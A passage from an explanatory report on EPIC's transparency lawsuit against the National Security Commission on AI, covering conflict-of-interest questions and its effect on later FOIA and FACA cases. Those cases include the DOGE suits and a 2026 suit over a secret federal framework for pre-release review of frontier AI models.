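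More seriously, Schmidt was commenting on unpublished legislation through the commission while advising a company with a large stake in AI. The public could not have known this from the commission's reports. The emails do not show whether his advice changed either bill.

The emails also show that on 22 April 2019, six weeks after the commission's first meeting, Bajraktari asked Schmidt and Work for permission to seek an extension from October 2020 to March 2021. He wanted the extra months partly to present the report to the incoming administration. Both men agreed that morning.

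In July, while thanking Senate staff, Schmidt mentioned that he was still working on scenarios, including what the United States should do if China annexed Taiwan "in some way" and the supply of the fastest chips, made there by TSMC, fell to zero.

### A 38-page disclosure form

EPIC had also asked for the members' financial and ethics disclosures. It learned from the November 2020 production that Schmidt's form was 38 pages long, although such forms are usually a dozen pages at most, but it did not get the form itself. Apart from the letter and the index, the only records EPIC lists from that production are the emails of Catz, Horvitz and Jassy. Schmidt's form was probably among the 155 pages that the commission withheld in full that month. If so, it made up about a quarter of them.

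A long form suggests extensive financial interests but does not show a conflict with any particular recommendation. To judge whether there was one, the public would have needed to know what Schmidt owned and whether he had stepped aside from any decisions.

Journalists were also looking into Schmidt's investments. In January 2021, EPIC pointed to an *American Prospect* article on his role in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that marketed AI systems to the Defense Department. EPIC said only that the article had highlighted its FOIA request, which does not show that the magazine's findings about the company came from the lawsuit.

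### Meetings in public

The full commission met in private five times between March 2019 and January 2020. On 6 July 2020, five weeks after McFadden's FACA ruling, it announced its first public plenary. It held the meeting on 20 July and posted a recording and the meeting papers online. The members unanimously approved all 35 recommendations before them.

More public meetings followed, including a virtual one on 8 October. At the last, on 1 March 2021, the members approved the final report.

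The public could now hear the commissioners discuss recommendations before voting on them. But a unanimous vote on 35 items suggests that the members had settled most of their differences beforehand, and the working groups had always done the detailed work. EPIC's chronology of the case lists no public working-group sessions, so the groups probably kept meeting in private.

### Public comments and the final report

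The commission asked for public comments on AI policy in late May 2020, a few days before the FACA ruling, so the ruling cannot have prompted the request. The pending lawsuit may have, since EPIC had pressed for public input from the start, but nothing in the released emails confirms this. The commission had also looked for outside ideas before EPIC sued. In June 2019, Bajraktari recommended the call for essays in *War on the Rocks* as a way to reach people the commission was otherwise unlikely to hear from.

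In its comments, EPIC urged the commission to recommend that Congress set government-wide principles and safeguards for AI. It proposed building on two existing frameworks, its favoured Universal Guidelines and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It wanted "express, binding limits" on the use of AI, and warned that the commission could not "simply kick the can down the road" when governments, civil society and companies had already done much of the groundwork.

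The commission went part of the way. By EPIC's account, the final report recommended:

- assessments of the risks and impact of federal AI systems
- updated standards for privacy notices and privacy impact assessments
- an independent auditor for AI systems
- a stronger role in AI for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog
- a task force to recommend legal restrictions on the use of AI

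The report proposed no substantive limits for Congress to enact, and it did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. The task force came closest to what EPIC wanted, but it left the choice of limits to a later body.

These safeguards contrast with the interim report of November 2019, which EPIC had criticised for attacking European data protection law and seeking greater "government access to data on Americans". The open meetings cannot fully explain the change, because the commission was already recommending privacy protections before they began. In early May 2020 it said that contact-tracing apps for COVID-19 should collect minimal data and require explicit consent, and it asked Congress to have the Federal Trade Commission regulate them. EPIC had sued and won its FOIA ruling by then, so the lawsuit that opened the commission's records and meetings may also have influenced its recommendations,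 though this is a guess.

### The settlement

EPIC's claim for attorney's fees remained after the final report. On 7 July 2021, EPIC announced a settlement that resolved the claim and ended the case, but it did not say how much the government would pay. The commission disbanded in October, when its legal mandate expired.

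## What the case meant for later advisory bodies and lawsuits

McFadden's two opinions are federal district court decisions, so they may persuade other judges but do not bind them, even in the same court. McFadden himself could depart from them in another case. EPIC and the government settled before the D.C. Circuit, whose decisions bind that court, had reviewed either ruling.

The December opinion also added little law, because *Energy Research* had already settled the point. The June opinion went further by finding that one body could fall under both laws. That finding helps a plaintiff only if Congress has labeled the body part of the executive branch, the body can only advise, some of its members are temporary or come from outside the government, and no exemption applies. Congress can change any of these features by adding a sentence to a statute.

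### Deciding openness in advance

The closest successor to the AI commission is the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created in the NDAA for fiscal year 2022. It too was a temporary body studying a technology and national security, and Schmidt was again a member, but Congress placed it in the legislative branch. FOIA covers only the executive branch, so EPIC's winning argument about records would fail against it. The commission is also expressly exempt from FACA, as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission was. Without that exemption, FACA might apply, because the law's definition depends on whom a committee advises, and a legislative commission might advise the President as well as Congress.

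The wording does not establish that Congress changed the branch because of EPIC's victory. Congress had kept the Solarium commission out of the executive branch in 2018, before EPIC sued. It could also have had other reasons for the change, such as avoiding the constitutional doubts that arise when members of Congress appoint most of an executive body.

Congress made the opposite choice for the National AI Advisory Committee. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, it told the Secretary of Commerce to establish the body as an advisory committee. The committee operated under FACA, held announced public meetings and published its papers.

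In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order telling the Homeland Security Department to set up an AI Safety and Security Board under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002. That section lets the secretary exempt a committee from FACA if the secretary publishes a notice of its creation, purpose and membership. The secretary could therefore decide whether FACA's rules on open meetings applied to the board, even though industry had at least as strong a presence on it as on the AI commission. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

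| Body | Position in government | FOIA | FACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Executive branch | Covered | Covered |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission | Outside the executive branch | Exempt | Exempt |
| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | Legislative branch | Not covered | Its branch alone does not settle the question |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Advises the President and federal agencies; set up by Commerce | Applies to Commerce's records | Covered |
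| AI Safety and Security Board | Advises Homeland Security | Applies to the department's records | Secretary may exempt it |

### Work done in subgroups

Even a committee that FACA covers can do much of its work in private through subgroups. In a separate case, EPIC sought the records of subgroups of the Drone Advisory Committee, which advised the Federal Aviation Administration. The D.C. Circuit held in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Drone Advisory Committee* (2021) that FACA did not require the committee to disclose those records. FACA's definition of an advisory committee includes "any subcommittee or other subgroup", but only if the group exists to advise the President or an agency. The drone subgroups advised only their parent committee.

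The drone decision came after the AI commission had held its last meeting, so it did not affect which meetings the public could attend. But it binds every district judge in Washington, and its reasoning fits the commission's working groups, which reported to the full commission. In its September 2019 request, EPIC had asked for access to the meetings of "any subcomponent" of the commission. After the drone decision, it would have struggled to get a court to order that access.

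Some subgroup work must still be made public. A paper that reaches the parent committee falls under that committee's duty to publish because it has been, in FACA's words, "made available to" the committee. The General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, also requires a subgroup to meet openly if the parent committee will adopt its recommendations without further deliberation. Committees can easily comply with both rules. Staff can send the parent committee only the finished recommendation and keep the drafts within the subgroup, and a short public discussion before the vote probably counts as deliberation.

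### The lawsuits over DOGE

The definition of an agency was disputed again in 2025, when President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending and staff. *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. DOGE Service* (2025) began with three records requests from the watchdog group, known as CREW. The White House budget office agreed to expedite the two it received. The DOGE Service refused to process the third, saying it was not an agency under FOIA.

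In March 2025 Judge Christopher Cooper found that the U.S. DOGE Service was probably an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. Trump had placed the service in the Executive Office of the President, so Cooper applied the functional test, according to a Department of Justice case summary (2025). CREW could not use the commission rulings to avoid that test, because McFadden had accepted that it determines whether units inside the White House are agencies.

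EPIC could prove its point by quoting a statute, but CREW needed evidence of what DOGE did, and the government resisted handing it over. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, which in June 2025 sent it back with instructions to narrow CREW's demands. It also delayed American Oversight's lawsuit. In that case's *Joint Status Report*, DOGE agreed to preserve records covered by eight requests but said it would produce none. The judge paused the case on 10 September 2025 until the courts had settled the scope of CREW's inquiries.

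McFadden's June opinion could even help the government in such cases. He looked for power to compel information or make binding decisions, which is hard to show for a body that works largely through other agencies' officials. But his opinion concerned a commission that only advised, and CREW alleged that the DOGE Service did much more than advise.

Other plaintiffs used both disclosure laws. The Center for Biological Diversity (2026), an environmental group, accused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other bodies of violating FACA and FOIA by concealing the work of DOGE teams inside them. The strategy resembles EPIC's but does not depend on McFadden's theory of dual status, because the EPA is plainly an agency and the plaintiff can argue that a team inside it is a separate advisory committee.

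### A new suit over frontier AI

On 1 September 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit concerned with authoritarian government, filed a lawsuit closer in subject matter to EPIC's. It seeks records about federal control of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The defendants are two White House offices (the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

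The suit concerns two programmes that came out of an executive order of 2 June 2026. Under the first, a voluntary framework, AI developers give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to certain models. Selected "trusted partners" then receive early access. The second, GOLD EAGLE, is a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and fix software vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the text or terms of each programme, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it.

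The government had already shown how much power it might use. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and the company suspended two of its models worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

Protect Democracy sent its requests on 7 August. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) answered within the ten days allowed for a ruling on expedited treatment. It said that limited resources would delay its response beyond 20 days. ONCD (2026) reported receiving just 13 requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year, but it had a backlog of 144.

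Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) cites McFadden's December 2019 opinion in EPIC's case as precedent that requests for records about federal AI policy can be urgent. McFadden had refused to dismiss EPIC's claim for expedited processing, accepting its argument that policy on AI "could reshape privacy and human rights". The opinion supports Protect Democracy on urgency, but it decided only that EPIC's claim could proceed. Protect Democracy wanted a preliminary injunction, which McFadden had denied EPIC.

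Protect Democracy could cite more specific deadlines than EPIC could. GOLD EAGLE relied on legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information, which were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. California legislators were also about to vote on an AI standards bill. Protect Democracy asked for the records by 30 September.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement that the two sides reached in September. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October, ONCD replied for all four defendants that they had found 30 records and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White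 House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives this breakdown from the government's index:

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Framework document dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

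Exemption 1 protects classified national security information, Exemption 3 covers material that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The index has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

The claim that the framework is classified looks vulnerable. According to Protect Democracy, a White House official said in August that the fact that things were unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the text afterwards, or the remark may have been careless, but the government will have to explain why its claim differs from the remark.

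Exemption 5 raises another problem because it generally protects discussion before a decision, not the decision itself. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official called the framework "complete". The next day, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that companies had met at the White House to review the current draft. If the document was final, it is harder to claim that it was part of internal deliberations. Sharing it with companies outside the government may weaken that claim whether or not it was final.

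### Does the functional test matter here?

The *Soucie* test applies in principle to ONCD and the science office, because both belong to the Executive Office of the President and so fall under FOIA only if they pass it. The science office is the modern counterpart of the one that passed the test in *Soucie*.

So far the test has not been the obstacle. The science office has FOIA regulations, and ONCD proposed its own in March 2026 and reports on the requests it receives. The October letter relied on exemptions, whereas the DOGE Service denied that FOIA applied to it. Commerce and the Treasury are clearly agencies. The test could still matter if ONCD changed its position, because companies sent it the customer lists that officials used to identify the trusted partners.

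Protect Democracy brought only FOIA claims. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, but FACA does not normally apply when officials ask companies for their individual views, because no committee is giving advice as a group. An administration can therefore consult industry extensively without creating a body like the AI commission, leaving outsiders to ask for the records later.

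### The argument over closed advice

Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, based the case for openness on conflicts of interest. In *Playing Both Sides* (2022), he argued that Google, Oracle and Amazon stood to profit from recommendations their executives had helped to write. He also confirmed that the commission had withheld Schmidt's financial disclosure form in full, so the public could not check Schmidt's interests against his advice even after the meetings were opened.

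People can also influence the government without serving on one of its committees. Winters cited *Politico*'s reporting that Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid the salary of an official at the White House science office. After the commission closed, Schmidt, Robert Work and Ylli Bajraktari set up the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private group that one of Schmidt's funds pays for. FOIA and FACA do not give the public a right to see its internal papers or attend its meetings.

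The witnesses in the 2026 suit stressed a different problem with secrecy, that it is hard to plan around unknown rules. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said legislators could not make state standards fit a federal framework they were not allowed to read. Tom Chavez, an investor in new AI companies, said secrecy favoured established firms with access to officials. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test AI systems, said investors could put a price on burdensome rules but not on unknown ones. Arthur Rothrock runs a legal software company that lost access to Anthropic's models in June without notice, and he could not find out whether his competitors were among the trusted partners. Protect Democracy collected these statements to support its own motion, and the business witnesses have money at stake. Still, they need to see the framework more than most people needed to see the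 commission's drafts, because it may already affect which models they can use.

ONCD said that releasing the framework and partner records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partner lists came from confidential customer information. These are serious reasons to withhold particular details, such as a weakness in a model or the name of a sensitive customer, but less convincing reasons to withhold every line of the rules.

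The argument for candour is broader. Its best-known statement is in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), where Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that people who expect their remarks to become public may hold back out of concern for appearances and their own interests. He was writing about a President's advisers. The argument is weaker for executives on a public commission because the public needs to assess their interests, though they too may be less willing to admit doubts or criticise an agency in public.

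Under FACA, a committee can close the part of a meeting that deals with classified material, but since Congress amended the law in 1976, committees have had no general right to close meetings merely to encourage frank discussion. Anyone who thinks candour should come first is arguing for an exemption from FACA, and Congress has granted such exemptions before.

Where FACA does not apply, slow responses to FOIA requests can have much the same effect as secrecy. Adam Marshall wrote in *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, that the federal backlog of FOIA requests had reached a record in fiscal year 2025. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request. Marshall wrote that many reporters had stopped using FOIA for any work with a shorter deadline than a book.
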